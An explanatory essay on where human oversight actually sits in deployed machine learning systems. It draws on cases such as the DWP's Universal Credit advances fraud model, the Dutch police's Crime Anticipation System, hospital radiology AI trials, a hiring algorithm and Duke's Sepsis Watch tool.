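# Where human oversight sits in deployed machine learning systems

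## What is a human in the loop, and how is that person's work studied?

Machine learning systems find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases. Banks use them to score loan applications, and welfare offices use them to flag claims that may be fraudulent. Human oversight is the work people do to keep such a system from causing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberately monitoring what the system does and intervening when necessary. The EU's AI Act requires oversight of this kind for high-risk systems. Campaigners and scholars often ask for more. They want "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, which means that people can understand, influence and answer for what a system does.

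People frame the problem that a machine learning system addresses, collect the data and choose how suspicious a case must look before anyone examines it. They may later watch for errors or hear appeals. This whole chain is called the pipeline, and people can act, or fail to act, at every point along it. Organisations that deploy machine learning commonly say that a human makes the final decision, but that claim is hard to assess on its own because the final decision is only one of many.

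### One benefit claim, from framing to appeal

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people with little or no income. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. Since May 2022, the department has used a machine learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

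The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) framed the problem long before any request reached the model. Auditors had reported around 100,000 fraudulent advance claims over eighteen months, a figure the department's top civil servant repeats in a letter to Parliament (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). DWP could have checked everyone, as it did when it made all new claimants attend an appointment before it paid an advance, but it now considers universal checks inefficient. It chose to score requests for risk and check a few.

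DWP explains in its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, that the model learns from the characteristics of claims and the outcomes of past advances. Those outcomes serve as the labels, "fraud" or "not fraud", that the model is trained to reproduce. If a past outcome was a refusal by a member of staff, the model learns that person's judgement, including any mistakes. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because DWP withholds its description of the development data under freedom of information law.

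The model estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, DWP staff review requests that score above a threshold. Whoever sets this threshold affects more claimants than any single reviewer does. Lowering it lets less fraud through but delays more honest people.

A flagged request goes immediately to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. In many organisations the employee would also have to interpret the model's score, but DWP hides the score, does not reveal that a model made the referral, and mixes in requests from a control group. This design guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or to miss what the machine misses. It works only if staff cannot guess whether a referral came from the model or the control group.

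DWP writes that "All payment decisions are made by a human", yet in the same record it compares flagged requests with those "approved automatically". Most likely, staff decide the flagged requests and the control group, other fraud controls delay some more, and the rest are approved without human review. This is faster for most claimants, since a flagged request that staff approve takes a day longer at the median. But it limits which errors reviewers can correct. They can approve requests from honest claimants whom the model flagged, but a fraud that the model missed is likely to go undetected unless the request is in the control group or another fraud control catches it. Refusals are also rare. Schofield reports that staff refused around 7,000 flagged requests in three years, or roughly one for every 600 advances paid.

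The next stage, monitoring, also uses the reviewer's decision. DWP's fairness assessment of July 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when staff went on to refuse payment. It reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. A model could achieve that ratio and still raise many false alarms. If staff refused 2 in 100 randomly chosen requests and 6 in 100 flagged ones, for example, the model would be three times as good as random selection but wrong about 94 in every 100 people it flagged.

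The control group partly protects this comparison, because staff who refused too readily would refuse control cases too. It doesn't protect comparisons between groups of claimants. If reviewers were harsher on young people, their refusals would make the model look right to flag young people. The analysts found that the model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but staff were no more likely to refuse them. The model also flagged some age groups more often, although its referrals for those groups were less often correct. DWP judged the concern about discrimination "minimal" but still decided to retrain the model.

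At the last stage, a claimant can appeal a refusal through the ordinary route or ask again. There is no separate appeal process for requests the model picked out. DWP protects the review by not telling the reviewer that a model picked out the request, but this also makes the claimant unlikely to learn of the model's role from the refusal.

The Advances model still appeared to be in use in August 2026, when a watchdog closed an inquiry into it. In October a minister said in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that DWP uses no AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Because of the word "directly", the answer could be true even if a model sends requests to a reviewer first, so it does not settle whether the Advances model is still running. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by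 November the department was testing another model, which selects Universal Credit claims for review, and was again promising that staff would make all the decisions.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must act before a system's output takes effect, such as the employee who receives a flagged advance request. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene in what it does. DWP's analysts come close to this, since they watch totals over a year and step in by retraining the model. People are out of the loop when nobody acts on a case or watches it, which seems to be true of the requests that go through automatically.

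So one modest government system has all three arrangements at once. Anyone assessing it has to ask at which point a human is in the loop and for which cases, not only whether there is one.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers by time and scale. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, such as a radiologist who fixes an AI-written report. Systemic overseers look at many cases together and redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. An organisation can be strong in one kind of oversight and have nobody doing another. A reviewer who handles requests one at a time is unlikely to notice that the model flags one age group too often.

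These people may also want different things. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) separates the politicians and managers who set a system's goals from the staff who decide individual cases. The paper proves that managers who ignore the changes staff make to recommendations can choose the wrong algorithm for their own goals, even if staff may change only a small share of them. It suggests working out the worst result staff could produce with each candidate algorithm, given the changes open to them, and picking the algorithm whose worst result is best. A caseworker with discretion can undo a fair policy as easily as soften an unjust one, so the human is not always the safeguard that people usually picture.

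A person's place in the loop also tells us little about what that person does there. Four possibilities matter:

- **Intervening.** The person changes what happens. The usual form is an override, a decision that departs from what the system recommended, but stopping the system or moving its threshold counts too.
- **Approving after a check.** The person lets the output stand, having looked at evidence that could have led to a different result.
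- **Rubber-stamping.** The person lets the output stand without such a check.
- **Being absent.** No person considers the case at all.

Whether or not an operator checks an output before approving it, the record is usually the same, a click on the same button. For the affected person, an unchecked approval is little different from having no human involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes this view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and the paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it. It recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume that the system is deciding by itself.

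A person can also check carefully and still have no power to change the result. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" in such arrangements, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

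### How researchers find out what people do

Policy documents are the easiest evidence to get, but they describe how the work should go. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people can learn from such documents. Eight participants, among them city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners, mapped one entry in a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers judge who is eligible for welfare. They could learn from the register that the caseworker makes the final decision, but not under what conditions. One participant suspected that time pressure, and having to justify any departure from the tool's advice, would push caseworkers to follow it. That is plausible but untested, because the study did not observe caseworkers at work.

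Ethnographers observe people at work over long periods, usually adding interviews and documents, so that they don't have to guess how the work is done. An ethnographer in the office that handles DWP's referrals could sit beside the staff for months to see whether they open the evidence or go by the first screen, and whether they have worked out which referrals come from the model. She might find workarounds, such as a phone call to the claimant that appears in no procedure, or informal delegation, where a senior officer formally decides but a junior colleague does all the reviewing. If a caseworker remarked that the referrals had seemed odd since the last retraining, the ethnographer could trace whether the complaint reached anyone able to change the model. Laboratory experiments deliberately leave out most of this context, including the backlog and the manager.

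Ethnography has several weaknesses. One researcher can cover only one or two sites, and other sites may work differently. Researchers need an organisation's permission to observe it, so the organisations with the most to hide are the least likely to be studied. Observation and writing take years. Most long ethnographies of machine learning at work draw on fieldwork from before 2025, and organisations may since have replaced the systems they describe. Ethnographers also rarely learn how cases turned out, so they may watch a caseworker overrule a model and never find out which was right.

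Usage logs cover every case and can show how often staff depart from a recommendation and how long they take. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six American systems and uses the documented rate at which reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether oversight is merely nominal. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a low rejection rate can mean either that the system is accurate or that the reviewer isn't checking. Telling these apart requires the catch rate, the share of a system's errors that the reviewer stops, which can only be measured if the right answer is known from another source. DWP has no such source. Schofield concedes that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, so the reviewer's own verdict on a flagged request is treated as the right answer.

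Auditors can examine evidence that is closed to the public. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the Advances model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that the IMA visited DWP, saw classified information and took no further action. The IMA was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This provides some assurance, but the public cannot check the evidence. A model that does not use nationality can also still flag foreign nationals more often, through characteristics correlated with nationality, and DWP's own figures show that this model did so.

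Experiments give researchers a known right answer or a fair comparison, which the other methods lack. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong. The researchers could measure this harm because they knew which suggestions were wrong, but the study doesn't show whether the same doctors would do as badly in their own clinics. Field experiments come closer to showing how people perform in their actual jobs. *Better Together* (2025) reports one that ran for several years in child protection, with real caseworkers and families. It found that the algorithm reduced workers' tendency to investigate Black children, while the workers prevented some of the extra scrutiny that the algorithm alone would have brought on Hispanic children. Neither logs nor observation could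 have separated those two effects as clearly.

Studies of how people oversee AI systems in real work are still rare. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with software developers about how they supervise AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with tools. Its background section describes most writing on oversight as either largely conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. That section is not a systematic count, but Tschiatschek and colleagues similarly note that much research on algorithmic decisions never specifies what the human in the loop has the power to do. Studies of real work are rare partly because researchers have trouble finding people who can talk about it. Of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, 12 worked at the researchers' own company, because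 non-disclosure agreements and competition between firms made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

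## What do people decide before a model gives any output?

Reviewers see only the cases a model sends them. By then, other people have decided what the model predicts, which events enter its data, which answers count as correct and how high a score must be to prompt action. Organisations rarely call these people overseers. They include project managers, patrol officers, doctors and recruiters, and researchers have observed each group at work.

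### Choosing what to predict

A model predicts a target variable, something recorded for past cases, such as whether a borrower missed a payment. Organisations usually want to know something vaguer, such as whether a person is creditworthy, so somebody has to pick a measurable proxy for it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) adds two more choices to this stage: which inputs the model may use and which cases it will make predictions about.

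In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how one company decided what counted as a good sales lead. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm from June to November 2017. A subsidiary sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about how to judge a lead. Some looked at the person's salary, and others looked at whether the dealer had the right car in stock.

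They decided that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. But few dealers told the company whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they couldn't match people to dealers without that data.

The team turned to credit scores instead. It had scores for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges, which varied by supplier. The business analysts then proposed predicting only whether a person's score was above 500, because market analysis and word of mouth suggested that approval was much more likely above that level. For people in the 476–525 range, the model did little better than chance. Free tax data did not help, and the team could not tell whether commercial data would help without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the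 project.

The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer. With the cut-off at 500, people below it might never have reached one, even if some dealers had lent to people like them before. But matching would also have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that it was fairer. Staff did not explicitly debate these differences. They saw the cut-off largely as a way to tidy up overlapping ranges, and could easily have missed that they were also deciding who could get a loan.

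This was one project, and it never reached a customer, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects at the firm. More recent work suggests that the practice is common. The data scientists in *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) also made do with limited data and adjusted their target variable until it seemed good enough. They weighed its validity against how well they could predict it, how simple it was and what it would cost. They often acknowledged that the result was imperfect, but a reviewer who later sees only a score is unlikely to hear about those doubts.

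### Recording the data

Arrests are a common proxy for crime, but a poor one, because they also depend on whom the police choose to arrest. If developers train and test a model on the same flawed records, they will not see the flaw in its accuracy figures. The people who create the records therefore have a lot of influence over the model, even if they don't know it exists.

An ethnographer spent more than 100 shifts with emergency officers in a large Dutch city between September 2018 and April 2019. The Dutch police had introduced "data-driven policing" nationally in 2008 and had since hired data scientists to build tools including an algorithm that predicts crime. By then, the police database automatically linked officers to every incident they attended, so almost every call led to a report.

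The ethnographer mostly saw officers cope by changing the police work itself so that there was less to report, rather than by writing misleading reports. Bicycle theft took hours to write up, and when the control room asked for a patrol near the end of a night shift, no officers answered. Officers also marked themselves unavailable while they were driving around free. On one such night, the control room described several men pushing a girl into a car. Two officers who had marked themselves unavailable were very close, but they had already driven past the place by the time the control room realised this.

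The fixed labels in the reporting system caused other problems. One officer found a man sleeping on a station platform the man was banned from, but the officer could not select "trespassing" in the system. A colleague suggested changing the location to the waiting area. This let the officer record the correct offence, but the location was wrong.

Officers also worried about how long a label would stay with someone. When a shoplifter had no record and had taken something cheap, protocol called for an arrest, but officers tried to persuade the shop owner to settle for a fine and a ban, which kept the person out of the database.

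Some of these decisions were humane, and an officer who keeps a first offender out of the database limits what any later model can learn about that person. But incidents that officers leave unreported can't be reviewed later. The gaps are also systematic, because they depend on how tedious the form is, how late it is in the shift and how sorry the officer feels for the suspect. A model trained on these reports would probably underestimate bicycle theft in the early morning. The size of such distortions is unknown because the ethnographer did not count the missing incidents.

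Gundhus, Skjevrak and Wathne (2025), in *Negotiating Digital Traces*, found related habits in two Norwegian police units. Norway's official doctrine treats data as raw material that analysts can make objective by keeping their own values out of it. In practice, gut feeling influenced what officers entered into the crime intelligence system. They mostly gathered information that was already available, about the same individuals and problems. Managers used the resulting reports to set priorities. This was not machine learning, which the paper discusses mainly as a future development, but a future model could learn from the same records.

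The Dutch and Norwegian habits probably distort the data in the same direction. Dutch officers spared people who had no record, while the Norwegian units kept collecting information about people they already knew. A model trained on either set of records would have much more evidence about people known to the police than about everyone else.

### Setting the "correct" answers

Developers also need a right answer for each past case, which they call the ground truth. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, the algorithm learns what to predict from these answers, and developers then measure its accuracy against them. Many developers pay annotators to supply the answers, but in medical imaging they often ask doctors.

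In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed 23 radiology managers at a major American hospital from January to November 2019 as they evaluated five AI tools. The managers started with AUC, a measure on which a tool scores 1 if it ranks every diseased case above every healthy one and about 0.5 if it guesses. The developers of a tool that estimates the age of a child's bones from an X-ray reported 0.989. A mammogram tool had scored 0.93, which was 0.11 better than radiologists. The hospital then tried all five tools on its own cases. None met expectations, and one manager called the brain tumour tool's results "atrocious".

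While looking for an explanation, the managers realised that AUC measures how well a tool agrees with its labels, and that many of the labels were opinions. The bone age tool's labels, for example, were averages of three radiologists' estimates. The experts who labelled mammograms had looked only at the current image, to keep the comparison with the AI even. The tool was therefore tested against a way of reading mammograms that the profession regards as malpractice in a clinic, where radiologists also look at a patient's earlier images.

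The hospital had to create its own ground truth for the trials and ran into the same problem. It used the average of two radiologists' estimates for bone age and a single radiologist's judgement for most of the breast images. When managers put one of their own brain tumour labels on a screen, they found patchy areas and disagreed about where the borders should be.

Managers also changed a label in a tool that sorts chest X-rays so that doctors can read the urgent ones first. They decided to count an enlarged heart as "normal" instead of "abnormal", which changed how many cases moved up the queue. If the tool went into use with that label, a patient whose only finding was an enlarged heart would wait longer because of a decision the managers made before anyone took the X-ray.

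The disappointing trials therefore don't show whether the tools, the hospital's labels, or both were poor. Catch rates have the same weakness whenever the right answer is only another expert's opinion.

The hospital moved ahead with three of the tools anyway. The chest tool is easy to defend, because doctors would still read every image and the managers mainly cared that it didn't miss urgent cases. For bone age and brain tumours, the managers reasoned that existing methods were so unreliable that a flawed tool might still be an improvement. They may have been right, but the hospital had no agreed way to recognise those tools' errors. The two breast cancer tools stalled, although biopsies and long-term follow-up can eventually show who was right. Getting that evidence for every case would have been slow and expensive.

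A hospital also couldn't easily correct a label later. American rules at the time allowed only "frozen" models, so any improvement to a tool needed new regulatory approval.

### Bringing experts back in

Developers sometimes try to avoid experts' opinions altogether. *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, is a two-year study of developers building a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers originally wanted to get the recruitment experts "out the loop" and use the data to identify who would do well. Working closely with the technology made both groups reflect on how they knew what they claimed to know. The developers went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and ended up combining it with machine learning.

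*Hiring Algorithms* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, helps to explain why experts are hard to remove. It reports 726 hours of observation, between October 2018 and April 2019, at a multinational that received over 10,000 applications a year for about 100 trainee jobs. The company had bought an AI tool whose vendor promised to eliminate bias. To train it, the human resources (HR) team picked 40 top-performing employees, who played games that measured traits such as assertiveness. The tool then scored each applicant by how closely their traits matched the employees'.

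The HR team had identified the top performers by their appraisal scores. An appraisal is usually a manager's opinion, so the tool still relied on human judgement as the thing it predicted. The HR team also used the tool to argue that its assessors were biased, because they tended to choose extraverted candidates while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. This is evidence of bias only if appraisals measure performance well. If managers undervalued extraverts, the assessors might have been right.

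The disagreement peaked in the spring of 2019. Human assessors had rejected some of the tool's top-scoring candidates, and the company had offered a job to someone who had bypassed the algorithm, which would have rejected him. The HR manager pointed out that either the human assessment or the algorithm's could be wrong. The company had little way to tell which, because it never saw how the people it rejected would have performed.

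Organisations may need their staff's expertise for as long as they use a system. *Dynamics of Data Work in AI Implementation Processes*, which covers one German case in manufacturing and one in administration, found that putting AI into use created extra data work. The organisations could not outsource this work because it depended on knowledge that only their staff had.

### Setting the threshold

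At the multinational, the data scientists used pilot results to calculate a fixed score below which the HR team would reject applicants. The HR team liked this because it treated everyone the same. When the less popular programmes ran short of candidates, recruiters started to adjust the threshold. They could require a match of at least 85% for the management programme in Germany, where the company was a sought-after employer, but not for a supply programme in the UK. They sometimes let through applicants who had missed the threshold by a single point. Van den Broek and colleagues report that the HR manager thought these exceptions were unfair and asked the data scientists for new thresholds that would last a whole recruitment cycle.

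An example shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit, and the office should not pay 500 of the claims. A model scores all the claims, and staff review only those that score above the threshold.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged for review | 1,500 | 400 |
| Wrong claims among those flagged | 400 | 250 |
| Correct claims among those flagged | 1,100 | 150 |
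| Wrong claims that no reviewer sees | 100 | 250 |

The low cut-off sends 150 more wrong claims to a reviewer, but it also delays 950 more people whose claims are correct. The better choice depends on how bad a wrong payment is compared with a delay. A data scientist who picks the cut-off from a chart is therefore making a policy decision, perhaps without realizing it.

The cut-off can also matter more than the quality of the review. Perfect reviewers stop 250 wrong claims with the high cut-off, while reviewers who recognise only 70% of the wrong claims they see stop 280 with the low one. The extra work might make them less careful, though. A team with 200 hours has 30 minutes for each claim with the high cut-off and only 8 minutes with the low one.

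The catch rate has a ceiling for the same reason. With the high cut-off, the model makes 400 errors, of which 150 are false alarms and 250 are misses. Reviewers can correct the false alarms but never see the misses, so even perfect reviewers could catch only about 38% of the errors. With the low cut-off they could catch 92%, but mostly because the model produces many more false alarms for them to correct, so a high catch rate isn't always a sign of a good system.

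To learn about the misses, the office needs something like DWP's control group. A random check of 1,000 unflagged claims would find about 12 wrong ones with the low cut-off and 26 with the high one. Without such a check, the people who set the threshold hear about long queues and annoyed claimants, which push them to raise it, but not about the wrong claims that got through. The recruiters, by contrast, lowered their threshold when they could see unfilled jobs, but they also lacked a comparable way to notice good applicants whom it had wrongly excluded.

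### Does this count as oversight?

Most of the people in these studies do not fit Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight, because they rarely see what the system does. A patrol officer who talks a shop owner out of pressing for an arrest won't find out how the missing report affected a crime prediction. The radiologists who estimated bone ages for a developer had no part in the hospital's trial, where the tool often disagreed with local doctors. People also tend to make these decisions before they know whether a project will succeed, and Passi and Barocas quote earlier work that found people rarely revisit the decisions "with a critical eye".

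These decisions affect many people, but if they counted as oversight, every machine learning system would count as overseen, because somebody chose its target and data. The word would then no longer distinguish good arrangements from bad ones. The patrol officers' decisions also do not amount to meaningful human control. The officers clearly had influence, but they had little chance to understand its effects, and nobody is likely to ask them to answer for a model's mistakes.

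A more useful test of oversight is whether the people who made a decision later see its results and can still change it. By that test, the hospital managers were overseers, because they compared the tools' output with their own doctors' judgements, changed a label and held back two of the tools. The recruiters were partly overseers, because they changed the threshold but saw only some of its effects. The car loan team's project ended before it had any results to look at. If the model had gone into use, staff checking its output could have corrected a wrong prediction about whether someone's credit score was above 500, but they would have had no particular reason to question the choice of 500 as the cutoff.

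## Who interprets a model's output before it reaches the decision-maker?

The person who makes a decision with a model's help may never look at the model, relying instead on somebody else to interpret the output and pass on a version of it. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) calls such people intermediaries, because they stand between a system's designers and its users, and argues that they may influence the results more than anyone else. When an organisation promises that a human will decide, it usually means the decision-maker, so outsiders can easily overlook the intermediary. Researchers have observed intermediaries closely in the Dutch police and at an American hospital.

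### Passing on crime predictions

The Dutch police built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to predict where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft would happen, so that managers could send patrols there. Data scientists finished the first version in 2013. By 2019 the police were using it nationwide, which, according to *Predictive policing*, made the Netherlands the first country to predict crime this way on a national scale.

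CAS divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, the data scientists assembled three years of history on 47 variables: 28 described crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 described the area, such as the average house price and the number of single-parent households. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. Squares above a threshold appeared on a weekly map, with darker colours for higher probabilities.

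Police managers rarely looked at the map. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The lead data scientist had expected this, since he thought the police selected people who would rather act than think. He and police management therefore gave the job of explaining the predictions to a group of back-office staff, who became known as intelligence officers. Until then, they had looked things up in police databases on request.

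*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* follows these officers over 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. The ethnographer spent 565 hours observing intelligence work at a police station in a large city, and she also joined the emergency officers on their shifts. CAS was already in use when she arrived, so her account of the earliest stage probably relies more on what people remembered.

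At first, the intelligence officers passed the predictions on without interpreting them. To produce the weekly overview, an officer picked a four-hour block from a drop-down menu 168 times, once for each of four crime types in every block of the week, and typed whatever appeared on the map into a Word document. The average overview had 28 time slots and 56 locations. The officers had little idea what the predictions meant, but they were afraid to leave out one that might come true, and they assumed the managers knew what the predictions were based on. The managers didn't know either, and found the lists too long to use.

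### Looking for reasons

The officers then tried to find out why a square turned red. One explained that if a prediction came from past crimes in the area, he could suggest extra patrols, but if it came from signs that the residents had money, the police would do better to warn them to improve their locks.

The data scientists answered by showing the officers which variables the model used and where the data came from. This didn't help, because the list was the same for every square. In an invented example of what was missing, each square starts with a low score because burglaries are rare, and the variables then raise it.

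| | Square A | Square B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Recent burglaries nearby | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Residents and houses | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Total score | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Probability of a burglary | 12% | 12% |

Both squares would appear on the map in the same colour, but the officer would want to send patrols to square A and warn residents in square B. He can't tell from a list of 47 variables which square he is looking at.

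The data scientists said that finding such patterns took mathematics that "probably extends beyond human reasoning". That may be true of choosing the 47 weights, but reading them afterwards takes only multiplication and addition. One officer said that even seeing the top three variables for each prediction would help. Such a breakdown would have answered much of the officers' question by showing what the model relied on, although it wouldn't have explained why burglars chose a street. If two variables overlap, the split between them is also partly arbitrary.

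The study concludes that nobody could cross the boundary between the officers and the algorithm. That seems too strong for a model this simple. The distance between the data scientists and the intelligence officers probably mattered at least as much. The data scientists worked in a different building, met the officers about twice a year and thought the officers had no need to understand the technical side. One data scientist said the officers "just get the maps."

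The officers gave up on the data scientists and searched the police databases for the reasons behind CAS's predictions. They wondered why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who come home from work to find a broken window can only report that it happened between about 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The officers worked out that CAS used the start of that period, which is when the residents left home. When they suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. An officer also reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars weren't allowed, and the lead data scientist answered that the place really was a parking area. He may have been right about the cars, but the officers had found a real weakness in the burglary times and could not get anyone to fix it.

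The intelligence officers had more success with the police. They printed out predictions, sat down with patrol officers and asked what they made of them. Managers told the intelligence officers to keep the lists short and to "dare" to add suspects. They cut the weekly list to five time slots and two locations and deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries in places with none the week before. They added notes about outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, and sometimes the names of people who had been criminally active in the area.

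This already went well beyond explaining the output, because only 2 of the 56 locations in an average week still reached the managers. The officers' rule about burglaries probably removed some of the most useful predictions, since the police already knew where last week's burglaries had been and needed a model mainly to suggest places they would not have thought of.

The data scientists had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, but the intelligence officers added individuals' names after the model had run. They may have had good grounds, since police have always watched known burglars. But someone who checked for profiling only in the algorithm would have missed this step.

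### Replacing the predictions

The managers were pleased with the new lists. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, the station won a national award, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. The fall is weak evidence that the algorithm deserved it, because it happened at only one station and could have other explanations, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime. The managers still invited the intelligence officers to present their advice for about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings.

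By then, the officers trusted CAS less than what they could find in the police databases. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool to store and label police reports. It calculated crime times from the whole period in which each past crime could have happened, and the officers could check how it got its figures. It only described past crimes, so the officers now made any predictions themselves. One of them said they would first see a problem and then check whether CAS supported their judgement. Used this way, CAS could make them more confident in what they already believed but was unlikely to give them new information. She said they eventually stopped referring to CAS.

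Nobody told the managers about these choices. The head of the intelligence department said at a meeting that his staff should keep them from management, who just needed a clear recommendation. The intelligence officers reduced their presentation to a single slide of advice with no source. Managers looked at their phones during the explanations and then usually followed the advice. One manager still said that CAS gave direction to police work. Waardenburg and colleagues report a similar effect among police officers, who increasingly believed that algorithmic decisions were objective while relying more on the intelligence officers' opinions.

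A manager had to agree before any patrol moved, so the manager was formally the human in the loop. But managers mostly approved the advice they received with little scrutiny, and that advice wasn't the model's. This differs from cases where professionals openly reject a score, because a manager who hears about the rejection can ask for reasons.

The officers' advice may have been better than the predictions it replaced, because they knew about arrests, locks and local events that CAS left out. But they also had habits that could mislead them, such as discounting places with no recent burglaries, and the study doesn't establish whose forecasts were more accurate. This station was not necessarily typical, although intelligence officers from other stations also came to argue at their regional and national meetings that the predictions needed replacing.

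### What became of the system

The police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. Unusually, the entry identifies the intermediary. Under "human intervention", it lists staff at a police team's information hub, who use the outcomes and other police information to make a recommendation. At the station in the study, however, the recommendation no longer contained the model's output in any form, although a reader of the entry would assume that it did.

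In March, the justice minister, Van Weel (2026), told the Dutch parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. It no longer met the police's standards, and fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. When a member of parliament asked whether CAS had lacked clear goals and measurable criteria for success, the minister replied that the results of prevention are generally hard to measure. Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) were blunter in August, in a piece titled *Politie-algoritme ‘voorspelde’ jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* ("Police algorithm 'predicted' crime for years. Without proof that it worked").

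The minister has a point about prevention, but the fieldwork suggests a further problem with comparing crime figures before and after CAS. If staff send managers their own analysis and the managers think it comes from CAS, the comparison measures the staff's work as much as the model's. The fieldwork ended in 2019, so it cannot show how common this was in the system's last years.

Van Weel also assured parliament that CAS made predictions about areas, never about people, and that the police always needed current information and human judgement before they acted. The first statement fits the design of CAS, but managers at the station also received names that intelligence officers had added. The second is probably true, but it omits how little of that judgement the managers exercised themselves. Website voor de politie's *3 misverstanden over predictive policing* gives a similar assurance that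 the police team, not the system, decides. Its example is a run of car break-ins in Utrecht's parking garages in 2018, which showed up in the ordinary crime figures as well as in CAS, so it is hard to see what the model added.

### Relaying sepsis scores

Sepsis is an abnormal response to infection that can cause organs to fail, and it is the leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States. Early treatment improves patients' chances, but sepsis is hard to recognise. Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* describes Sepsis Watch, a tool that Duke University's health system began using in its emergency department in November 2018.

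*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which a nurse relays a model's output to the doctor. When a patient is admitted to the emergency department, a deep learning model estimates their risk of sepsis from the electronic health record. High-risk patients appear as cards on an iPad that the nurse checks regularly. The nurse phones the emergency doctor responsible for the patient and passes on the risk category. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks the patient on the iPad until the treatment is complete.

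The doctor makes the decision, but 27 interviews and over 30 hours of observation provide evidence that the nurse does much more than relay messages. Sendak and colleagues developed the tool and had an interest in its success, but the anthropologist who did this fieldwork had independent funding.

Duke's intermediaries, like those in the Dutch police, couldn't explain the model's output. The developers had deliberately given explanation a low priority. They argued that doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work, and that experts don't fully understand sepsis or even agree on who has it. They tried to earn doctors' trust by documenting the model thoroughly and testing it on the hospital's own patients. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a hospital should use a model, but it is less useful to a nurse on the phone with a doctor who wants to know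 why the model picked out a particular patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

The calls were awkward in other ways too. The nurses had not seen the patients they were phoning about, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the research. The calls also reversed the usual chain of command, since doctors expect to instruct nurses, and here nurses were prompting doctors to consider a diagnosis. One reaction, according to PS News (2023), was "Are you kidding me?"

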